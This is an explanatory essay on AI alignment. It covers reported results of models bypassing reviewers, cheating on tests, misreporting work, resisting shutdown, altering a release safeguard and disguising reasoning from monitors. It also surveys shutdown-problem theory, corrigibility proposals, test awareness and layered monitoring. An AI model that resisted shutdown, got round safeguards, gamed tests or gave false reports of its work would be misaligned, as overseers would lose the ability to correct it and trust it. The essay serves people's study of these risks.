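Newer models haven't always been better aligned, either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. GPT-6 Astra then reversed the decline in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests, among others:

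| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has just refused an action | Retrying the action or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access barrier blocks an office task | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| A security exercise is extremely hard, and cheating is possible | Making a substantial attempt to cheat | 55.4% | 0% |
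| Office software gives the model chances to cause unintended harm | Exposing data or making unauthorised payments, for example | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| A message board carries improper requests | Following them | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model couldn't have trained on them. This suggests that it learned something more general than how to pass particular tests. The fourth row gives results without the written policy that tells the model when to ask for approval. With the policy, which users get by default, the failure rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. The policy helped Sol, the less aligned model, a great deal, but it helped Astra only a little.

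OpenAI also simulated how the two models would handle 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automatic monitor flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a gap too large to attribute to chance if the cases were independent. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked for an emergency update, and the model altered a safeguard that allowed only approved versions of the software to go live. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million similar tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags.

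OpenAI warns that a model with no failures on a test may still fail elsewhere. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, was more sceptical. According to Transformer, Apollo thought Astra noticed the tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" for or against its alignment.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

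The model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing a job, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permissions with letting it push through obstacles. A model that has learned to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. If so, developers can't simply add alignment to a finished system, because the same training affects both how hard it works and how well it respects limits.

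Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes OpenAI's plan to find out what went wrong and use further training to reward the right behaviour. The reported cancellation shows that alignment tests can stop a release, even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. It also shows how quickly good results can disappear, since OpenAI had announced the improvements in GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier.

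OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* argues that developers are losing ground if scores only stay level, because the tests become more misleading and alignment becomes harder as models improve. That is plausible, though the tests still seem somewhat informative. In one study, OpenAI found that models that scored better on a test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use.

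Most of these figures come from the companies that built the models. Gray Swan's independent tracker, which iAfrica describes, measured how often models cheated to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker used only 25 scenarios, so small differences may not mean much, but the gap between 1% and 60% is hard to dismiss. It suggests that current methods work fairly well against this kind of cheating and that some companies use them much more effectively than others.

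### Whether developers can keep correcting their models

Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. According to Transformer, he argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no new model will suddenly become powerful enough to take over. He thinks this because new models need enormous investment and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been smooth. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

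Researchers can deliberately produce small-scale misalignment in real models and test remedies on it. OpenAI has also started to publish accounts of misbehaviour, beginning in September with six reports that accompanied *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, developers should see mild versions of a problem before they face a severe one.

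Pessimists answer that this works only while people can recognise failures and survive them. Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many current methods to start failing once models are superhuman. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are especially likely as systems go from weaker than people to stronger, because they gain many more possible actions, including ways to hide what they do.

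A weak AI system may behave well because misbehaving would gain it nothing. Its good behavior is some evidence of how it would act if it could take over, but not enough to justify trusting it with that power.

An episode in 2026 gives each side some support. Anthropic tested the alignment of its model Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's assessment, says that the tests found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared later in monitored use. Anthropic could then study those behaviours and improve its tests, as an optimist would hope. But it discovered them only after people had started using the model, and such a delay would be dangerous with a superintelligence.

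Developers also have to judge when small changes have added up to a large one. Anthropic based its safety argument for Claude Mythos 5.2 on its argument for earlier models, then considered what had changed. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, another commentary on a system card, the new model was better at acting covertly, which weakened parts of the argument, but Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low. The commentary mostly accepts this conclusion but raises the concern that a company could keep excusing each small change after the original argument had stopped being sound.

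The optimists are right that developers have repeatedly found and reduced misbehaviour, and that developers' methods work better than many people expected. Their assumption that conduct will change as gradually as ability is weaker. GPT-6.1 Astra got worse within one version, and the Hugging Face agents did real damage before anyone corrected them. Those failures were survivable because the systems had limited power, so they provide little evidence about a system that could end human control.

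Even if alignment can be solved, companies may not solve it in time. Russell thinks aligned AI is possible but doubts that companies will build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the standards expected of nuclear reactors. Greenblatt estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. According to Engadget, OpenAI has written that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

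### Whether alignment work speeds up the danger

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, objects that success in alignment could make the world less safe. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence provides, whether people or machines use it. A deep understanding of nature makes it easier both to cure diseases and to build weapons. If a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity exists, superintelligence could help people find it much sooner.

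Nielsen therefore treats alignment as a means to safety that can also make safety harder to achieve. He compares researchers to a swimmer who decides to strengthen weak arms. This helps at first, but a swimmer who cares only about arm strength will eventually swim worse. His main example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT acceptable to users and governments. ChatGPT's huge success then helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Alignment research keeps each new generation of models fit to sell, so companies can afford to build the next one.

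He also thinks an aligned world would be unstable. Armies, intelligence agencies and criminals can adapt the same techniques for their own purposes, and a system that simply seeks the truth is easier to build than one that respects limits people disagree about. Unless one organisation dominated everyone else, several groups would have superintelligences with conflicting aims. Nielsen fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He would prefer more people to work on institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

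GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of his argument. OpenAI had a more capable model but didn't release it because it wasn't aligned enough. With better alignment techniques, the company presumably would have. At least for now, poor alignment slows development.

Christiano had already considered this kind of criticism in a 2023 essay on RLHF. He argued that the technique had done little to speed up progress, because other methods worked nearly as well for the chatbots of the time, and that companies would have adopted it anyway as it became more useful. If he is right, safety researchers would have gained little time by holding it back. Nielsen could reply that even a small acceleration matters when it attracts so much money, and nobody can observe how AI would have progressed without RLHF.

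The objection also applies more to some alignment research than to the rest. Customers will pay for an assistant that is polite and stays within its permissions, so companies would work on that even if they weren't concerned about catastrophe. They have less commercial reason to find out whether a model has hidden aims that it would act on only once it was much more powerful. Yet that research matters more for superintelligence, and Nielsen's argument gives less reason to abandon it.

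Poor alignment is also an unreliable way to slow companies down, because it slows them only when they notice it and respond. Some of the warnings are incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and with a superintelligence such an incident could be a catastrophe.

Nielsen rejects the idea that aligning superintelligence would make humanity safe, though he says he isn't arguing that it should be left unaligned, and he accepts that keeping control of it might be helpful. This is a strong objection to the claim that alignment would be enough. Even if a company built a superintelligence that refused to act against people, the world would still need a way to deal with anyone who built one that didn't refuse.

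## What a solution would have to guarantee

Nielsen judges alignment by whether it would make the whole world safe. Carlsmith uses a lower standard, which is to avoid a loss of control and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. By loss of control, he means that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people end up powerless or dead.

People could lose control without any single AI planning a takeover. Many AIs could go rogue separately and keep fighting each other, much as humans became the dominant species without ever agreeing to. Carlsmith doesn't count power that people hand over willingly, for example when a company makes an AI its chief executive. He accepts that this could turn out badly, but treats it as a separate problem. His second goal requires only access to the benefits, so people would still meet it if they could use a superintelligence to cure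 cancer but decided not to.

### Avoiding, handling and solving

Carlsmith counts any loss of control as a failure on the alignment problem, and distinguishes three ways of keeping control: avoiding the problem, handling it or solving it.

People can avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, and no one has built one so far. They might still get most of the benefits. For example, a company could run thousands of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than its scientists and get much of what a superintelligent laboratory director would provide.

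A company handles the problem if it builds superintelligent agents but can safely use only some of the agents' abilities. For example, it might let its AI work only on mathematics, where a simple program can check the proofs, and leave laboratory work to people and weaker systems.

A solution would have to let people use the main beneficial abilities of superintelligent agents safely and in full. An AI running a laboratory, for example, would do the work as well as it can and not go rogue. Carlsmith aims for this but would settle for safety without the benefits if necessary, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure".

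His definition of solving the alignment problem doesn't mention the AI's aims. If supervisors could somehow get full and safe use out of a superintelligence with terrible aims, he would say they had solved it. So someone can agree that people need to solve the problem in his sense and still expect containment and control to be part of the solution.

### Stricter standards

Carlsmith describes several more demanding standards and sets them aside. Each makes sense for someone in a particular position.

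| Standard | What it requires | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | The ability to build even the most capable AI physically possible without losing control | Developers who mean to keep scaling up without help from their own AIs |
| Fully competitive safety | Safety measures so cheap that a careful developer can keep pace with the most reckless one | A careful developer in a race that nobody can slow down |
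| Permanent safety | No loss of control at any time in the future | Anyone making a decision that nobody could later reverse |
| Complete alignment | An AI with exactly the values that people would hold after ideal reflection | Anyone building an AI that will have unlimited power and accept no correction |

He doesn't think people today should try to work out how to build the most capable AI possible. They could ask the first safe superintelligence to help with the next one. If it couldn't find a safe way to continue, it could tell them so, and people working alone would hardly have done better.

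Carlsmith asks only that safe developers stay competitive enough with their actual rivals to prevent a loss of control. Reckless developers don't want to lose control either, so better information or shared safety techniques might make them more careful. He thinks aiming for permanent safety means trying to control the future too tightly. Complete alignment matters most if a superintelligence will be impossible to restrain or correct, which he doesn't assume.

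These are reasonable grounds for a company to adopt his standard, but a government would need more, because it has to protect its citizens from every developer's systems, including those of developers that haven't solved the problem. A company could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense even if a rival's rogue AI was already loose, or if the company had too small a share of the world's power to stop one. Carlsmith says that such a solution isn't enough to prevent a loss of control, even in the first few decades.

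### What the system would have to be like

Suppose a company accepts Carlsmith's standard and wants a superintelligence to run its laboratory. The AI may eventually have a takeover option, if only because the company has given it so much to run. The AI has to reject the first real option it gets. Developers can't rehearse this, because a test that offered a real chance of taking over would itself be dangerous.

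Developers can train the AI only in safe settings, where rogue behaviour can't succeed, and then rely on its good conduct carrying over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith divides this work into four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions in safe settings. Second, they make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there. Third, they learn enough about how trained behaviour carries over to predict what the AI will do in dangerous settings. Fourth, they write instructions that rule out rogue behaviour. Their predictions have to be right on what he calls the "first critical try", since they may not get another.

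The AI also has to be corrigible, because its developers will have made mistakes. They might need to change its goal because they specified the wrong one, training didn't instil the right one, or they changed their minds (Hudson, 2025, *Corrigibility Transformation*). Shutting the AI down is an extreme case of changing its goal.

People can't correct faults they don't know about, so the AI has to be honest about anything that bears on safety. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) treats this honesty as part of being corrigible. In the paper, a corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them.

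An AI that did nothing would meet all these requirements, so a solution must also guarantee that the AI puts full effort into its assigned work. This matters for safety as well as profit. If the laboratory AI quietly held back on alignment research, the company might conclude that a problem was insoluble when the AI could have solved it.

Finally, these properties have to last. A superintelligence may write software, create other agents, modify itself, and help design its replacement. If each new generation had an independent 1% chance of losing a given property, and nobody restored it, that property would survive 50 generations only about 60% of the time. Some researchers therefore hope for a "basin of corrigibility", in which a roughly safe AI helps people notice and fix its remaining flaws, so that small errors shrink with each generation. Carlsmith's standard requires something like this,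 because he wants superintelligences to help design later systems.

These requirements can conflict. An agent that tries hard to finish its work has a reason to stay switched on, and researchers have struggled to remove that reason even in very simple models.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues propose five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button. It shouldn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button, or try to get it pressed. Any new agents it creates should obey the button too. As long as nobody presses the button, it should pursue its normal goal.

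In an example with invented numbers, an agent scores 10 for finishing a task and 0 if someone shuts it down first. The chance that someone will press the shutdown button is 30%, and disabling the button lowers the agent's score by 1. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the button, it is certain to finish and scores 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the button, even though it gets no points for survival or power in themselves.

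The developers could pay the agent for shutting down:

| What the agent does | Expected value with no payment | Expected value with a payment of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 7 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 |
| Disables the button | 9 | 9 |

With a payment of 10, the agent has no reason to interfere. Somewhat different payments would also work here, because interfering has a cost. The agent has no reason to disable the button if the payment is above about 6.7. But if the payment is above about 11.4, the agent will get someone to press the button if it can do so at a cost of 1. The laboratory AI, for example, might do something alarming so that the staff shut it down. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if the payment is too low and try to get it pressed if the payment is too high. The safe range narrows as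 the cost of interfering falls, and at a cost of 0.1 only payments between about 9.7 and 10.1 are safe.

A fixed payment would soon be wrong. If a discovery raised the value of the AI's task to 50, a payment of 10 would be far too low. Stuart Armstrong therefore proposed adjusting the payment to match the value the AI currently expects from continuing. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants the switch to stay in place and keep working, but doesn't want to make anyone press it or stop anyone from pressing it.

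Soares and colleagues write a version of this adjustment as

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | pressed; a],

where *a* is the action the agent is considering, E stands for an expected value, U<sub>N</sub> is the value of its normal goal and U<sub>S</sub> is the value of shutting down properly. If someone presses the button, the agent gets U<sub>S</sub> plus this adjustment. The first term pays the agent what it would have expected without a shutdown, and the second cancels what it expected to gain from shutting down. The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't pay anything to change the chance of that happening.

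But the agent also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose a wire to the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent gets 10 if it ignores the wire and 9.9 if it repairs it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent always skips the repair, however small the loss of utility and however much harm a failed shutdown would do. In their example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site wouldn't make the machines obey the shutdown button if doing so took slightly longer.

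The adjustment also rewards the agent for manipulating when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it can expect 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the agent gets 10 as compensation after tails too. A more capable agent might arrange to be shut down after every disappointing result. It would also have a reason to stop people from shutting it down after results it considered good, which people might find horrifying.

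Soares and colleagues considered penalising deception and interference, but expected an agent to look for ways of influencing people that the penalties didn't cover. They concluded that even this small part of corrigibility was "wide open".

### Later attempts at corrigibility

One response, proposed by Russell, is to make the AI uncertain about its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the off-switch game, a model he and colleagues used to work out when this uncertainty gives an AI a reason to keep its off switch. Suppose an action is worth 10 if people would approve of it and −10 if they wouldn't, and the AI is 60% sure that they would. If it acts at once, it can expect 2. If it leaves the decision to a person who always judges correctly, it can expect 6, so it keeps the switch.

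The result changes if the person makes mistakes. With equal stakes on each side, the AI should defer only if the person's error rate is lower than the AI's own chance of being wrong. An AI that was 95% sure it was right would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 5% of the time. This is a poor basis for controlling a superintelligence, which might judge most things better than its supervisors. *The Veto Variable* adds that an AI with another source of the same information might disable the switch and consult that source before deciding.

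Soares and colleagues also pointed out that uncertainty doesn't help if the developers have misdescribed what the AI is uncertain about. In their example, an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) suggests giving an AI the goal of being shut down. An AI that learned to escape human control would then switch itself off, which would also warn people about what it could do. But such an AI might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this objection less serious than it looks, but the proposal makes the developers' control of the shutdown button very important.

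The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes instead to make the AI indifferent to how long it runs. The AI would prefer one outcome to another only when it ran for the same length of time in both, so it would have no reason to delay a shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave almost exactly this way in a simple game of collecting coins on a grid. He objects that the training makes the agents less useful. If pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, an ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, while the indifferent agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers.

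Hudson claims to avoid this loss. His method first gives the agent a way to refuse a shutdown without penalty. In the earlier example, leaving the button alone and refusing is worth 10, while disabling the button is worth 9, so the agent no longer has a reason to disable it. The developers then score every action as if the agent will refuse, and add a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting. Leaving the button alone and accepting a shutdown now scores 10.1, while disabling it scores at most 9.1, so the agent goes straight to work and lets people stop it.

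Each score includes a forecast of long-term results, so the agent can still plan well. But it chooses only by the score of its next action, so it gains nothing by surviving to collect later scores. Hudson proves that this makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance, and he extends the method to agents that the first one creates. The method worked in simple grid games. When he put the idea into the prompts of language models, they were much less likely to disguise their reasoning to evade a monitor and avoid shutdown.

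The proof requires that sabotage lower the agent's score at least a little, because otherwise blocking shutdowns could score as well as honest work. It also requires that the same action have the same results whatever goal the agent has, which might not be true if people inspected its goal and reacted to it. The larger difficulty is that Hudson's proof applies to a goal that developers have specified, and training might produce a system with some other goal, as it did with the laboratory AI that learned to please its evaluators.

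Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can satisfy all five conditions in every setting where the agent can shut down, tamper with its reward, or cause disasters that the reward mistakenly counts as good. His agent instead has five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. He sets the weights so that no success at the task can make up for a failure on a safety score. New agents have to inherit the same five scores.

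In the one-step version, Nayebi proves that the agent always waits for approval and keeps the switch available. If it learns its scores imperfectly, the chance of a failure rises in proportion to the errors. His result for longer tasks is much weaker. By his definitions, it applies only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, and the limit on the chance of failure then contains a factor that exceeds 400 million within ten steps. The learned scores would have to be almost perfect for that limit to be useful. Nayebi also says that existing measures of honesty and side effects work for short chats but would need more development for agents that work for hours.

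These results are progress, because in 2015 nobody had a precise goal that met all five conditions. But they don't show how to train a corrigible superintelligence.

### Is shutdown really so hard?

Thorstad suspects that researchers have made the problem look harder than it is. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things when nobody says anything, but when he tells it to drop one, it prefers to drop it and does. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop on request. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, especially if people say how worried they are.

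Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88–95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, o3 avoided it 2% of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still did 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

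Models from 2025 mostly stopped when they clearly understood that they should. This fits Thorstad's view that much of the resistance came from confusion about the task. But none of these models could have gained much by resisting, and a failure rate of 2% would be far too high for a superintelligence. Thorstad's dog comparison also assumes an AI that cares what people want. If training reliably produces such an AI, shutdown may well be easy, but corrigibility is meant to protect people when training has gone wrong.

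### Obedience or shared values

An AI could be safe because it obeys people or because it wants what they want. Yudkowsky calls the second kind a "sovereign" if its values are so good that people could let it reshape the future without ever correcting it. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for something closer to obedience, which he expects to be considerably easier.

Whether an obedient AI accepts shutdown depends on the kind of obedience it has. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, so that it could follow more of them later. Carlsmith wants an AI that chooses each action by whether it follows instructions now. He compares it to a person who won't lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. Such an AI would obey an order to shut down even though it could then follow no further instructions.

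Some of the AI's instructions will still involve long-term results. If a company tells its AI to make as much money as possible in ten years without breaking the law, the AI has a reason to look for harmful schemes that the law doesn't forbid. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. Absolute prohibitions aren't a good answer, because an AI with an absolute ban on lying might refuse to do anything with the slightest chance of counting as a lie. Carlsmith prefers strong but limited prohibitions. Developers have to make these strong enough to hold even when the AI has a very tempting chance to take over, without making the AI too cautious to use.

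Obedience also doesn't protect anyone from the person giving the orders. In Carlsmith's example, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of an army and tells it to invade a neighbouring country. Invading wouldn't make the general rogue, since the dictator intended it, but refusing to hand the army back would. Nayebi proves that an AI can be perfectly corrigible and do more harm than good, or do good overall while ignoring its off-switch. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the people in charge will switch the AI off when they expect it to do harm, which a dictator who wants the harm won't do.

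An AI that shared humane values would refuse to invade. But if its values were slightly wrong, nobody could correct them, and Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that pursuing slightly wrong values to an extreme could produce a nearly worthless world. Even an AI with perfect long-term values might take control, because it could do more good that way. Shared values may therefore give people a good future without leaving them in charge of it. Someone would also have to decide whose values the AI should share.

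Developers can combine the two approaches to some extent. An AI could refuse to help with an invasion and still let people shut it down or retrain it, because refusing an order is different from resisting correction. This would stop a dictator who could only give orders, but one who could also retrain the AI could keep doing so until it agreed. People would therefore still need laws and institutions that limit who can retrain it.

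Neither approach settles what people would owe the AIs. Carlsmith worries that if AI systems turn out to matter morally, building obedient ones could mean creating a vast class of unpaid workers whom people alter and delete at will.

### How human-like do safe motives have to be?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce minds too strange to be safe. As Carlsmith reports their argument, training leaves an AI with a tangle of odd drives that happen to earn high scores. With so many drives, at least one will probably be open-ended, meaning the AI can always satisfy it further by using more matter and energy. Such an AI would therefore take over the world if it could, and the result would be worthless to people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is a better goal for now than a sovereign, but they expect attempts to build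 a corrigible AI to fail too.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he replied to Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks the motives may be less alien than this suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution, which couldn't make early humans care directly about spreading their genes because those humans had no concept of genes. But a language model already has concepts such as honesty when developers start to train its behaviour. The misbehaviour seen so far has also mostly served goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task, as it did when the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look very strange to anyone who fully understood them.

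He also doubts that one open-ended drive is enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. Unless success is almost certain, the AI's other motives could outweigh the drive, so limiting its options helps alignment work.

Carlsmith's main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how exact those motives have to be. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the situations where it could go rogue. People trust each other even though their ideas of honesty also differ in odd cases. Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats. It doesn't identify cats the way people do, and some specially altered pictures cause errors, but it works well on most new photographs.

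He argues that refusing to go rogue is more like recognising a cat than like drawing the most catlike picture possible. Someone who pushes a slightly wrong concept of a cat to its extreme may end up with something that isn't a cat. An AI that only has to recognise forbidden actions doesn't push its concepts nearly as far.

This is a good reply to the claim that motives have to be exactly right, but the pictures that fool the software are usually ones that somebody searched for. An AI that is trying hard to reach a goal may similarly search for a plan that counts as schmonest and still gives it power. The more capable it is, the more likely it is to find one. Carlsmith's argument therefore works best for AIs that aren't looking for loopholes, or that have few dangerous options to find.

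Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to reject power. If people have to rely on early systems in this way, he wants them to move quickly to something safer.

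## Evidence that a system is safe enough

A company that has tried to give its AI safe motives still has to find out whether it succeeded. Computability theory rules out a test that works perfectly on every possible program, and a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible, according to a 2024 Anthropic discussion of how developers might argue for the safety of advanced models. Developers can instead argue clearly that the chance of catastrophe is below some limit, though how low a limit they can support depends on the evidence.

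### What a passed test is worth

Good behaviour in a test is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned AI would have been less likely to behave well. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds of misalignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | misaligned) / P(pass | aligned).

Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its laboratory AI is misaligned, and that an aligned AI would pass 99% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2.5% if a misaligned AI would pass only 10% of the time, but only to about 19% if a misaligned AI would pass 95% of the time.

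A misaligned AI that plans ahead has a reason to pass safety tests, because a failure could get it retrained or switched off. If it misbehaved whenever it thought nobody was testing it, it would soon mistake a test for real use and be caught. An AI that recognised 90% of tests would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing 100 independent ones. But a more cautious AI could behave well whenever it was unsure, and would then pass all 100 without being especially good at recognising tests. Developers can't safely stage the situation that matters most, a real chance to take over, so such an AI could behave well until that chance came.

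Current models notice when developers are testing them, so Apollo Research put little weight on GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), which summarises an OpenAI article, more capable models pick up signs of an artificial setting and adjust their behaviour to what they think the developers expect. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about the test "metagaming".

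Metagaming may also make a model look less safe than it is. In a recent OpenAI study, models with higher metagaming scores obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. Perhaps a model takes a warning less seriously when it thinks the scene is staged. If so, the test would exaggerate the danger. Developers can't correct for test awareness until they know whether it makes a model look safer or more dangerous.

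A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one, since an aligned AI has no motive to fail. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed tests, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's reasons compelling in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. So tests can catch an AI that misbehaves carelessly, even if they can't rule out a careful one.

OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by watching models in real use and having AI auditors try to provoke misconduct. Fixed tests let the company compare generations of models and check that a repair worked, but they cover only problems it already knows about. The auditors can find new problems, though RBC-Ukraine notes that their success depends on their methods, access and resources. Their findings also don't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary work. Watching real use does show this, but only for situations the model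 has already encountered. The three methods together are much better evidence than any one alone, but none shows what the model would do with far more power than anyone has given it.

### Reasoning that people can read

Passing a safety test is stronger evidence if the company can see why the AI passed. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes this in its reasoning. If a model writes that it is probably being tested and should therefore behave well, the company has reason to discount the result.

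This source of evidence has become weaker. OpenAI measured substantially lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI advises developers to hide models' reasoning from the automatic graders used in training, so that models don't learn to disguise it.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) mention new designs that perform better but reason in ways that people find harder to follow, and suggest that managers weigh this risk before development starts. A company that adopts such a design gives up evidence about its safety that more thorough testing of the finished model may not replace.

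OpenAI wants readability to help determine how fast the industry advances. In late November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It proposes perplexity, along with other evaluations, as a basis for common benchmarks.

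Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub> to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Developers can compare these numbers fairly only if they use the same text and divide it into pieces the same way. Perplexity measures ability rather than safety. Developers could use it to tell when a model had become capable enough to need better monitoring, but they would need other tests to find out whether the monitoring was better.

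### Looking inside the model

Written reasoning can leave things out, so researchers also study the numbers a model computes as it works. They look for recurring patterns, called features, and try to match them to concepts such as deception. In one of its 2024 sketches, Anthropic imagined a developer who relied mainly on features to argue that a model was safe. The developer would list the concepts relevant to sabotage, find the matching features, and sort them by how worrying they were. Signs of deception would be a moderate concern, while signs of an intention to carry out a harmful plan would end the session.

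The imagined developer would test the detectors on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. At least one worrying feature would have to be active every time such a model misbehaved, and suppressing the features would have to stop the misbehaviour. The suppression test matters because a feature might accompany deception without helping to cause it.

The sketch also has a way to deal with test awareness. The developer gives the model the same problem twice, telling it once that it is in a test and once that it is talking to a real person with nobody monitoring. Each time, the developer alters the model's internal activity so that it treats what it was told as true. If the model does much better work when it believes nobody is monitoring, it has probably been hiding its abilities in tests. If it behaves worse, it has been hiding its motives. Developers can't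 make this comparison with ordinary tests, because the model may not believe what it is told.

By 2026, evidence of this general kind was in daily use. Help Net Security describes OpenAI classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The classifiers are the lowest layer of OpenAI's monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

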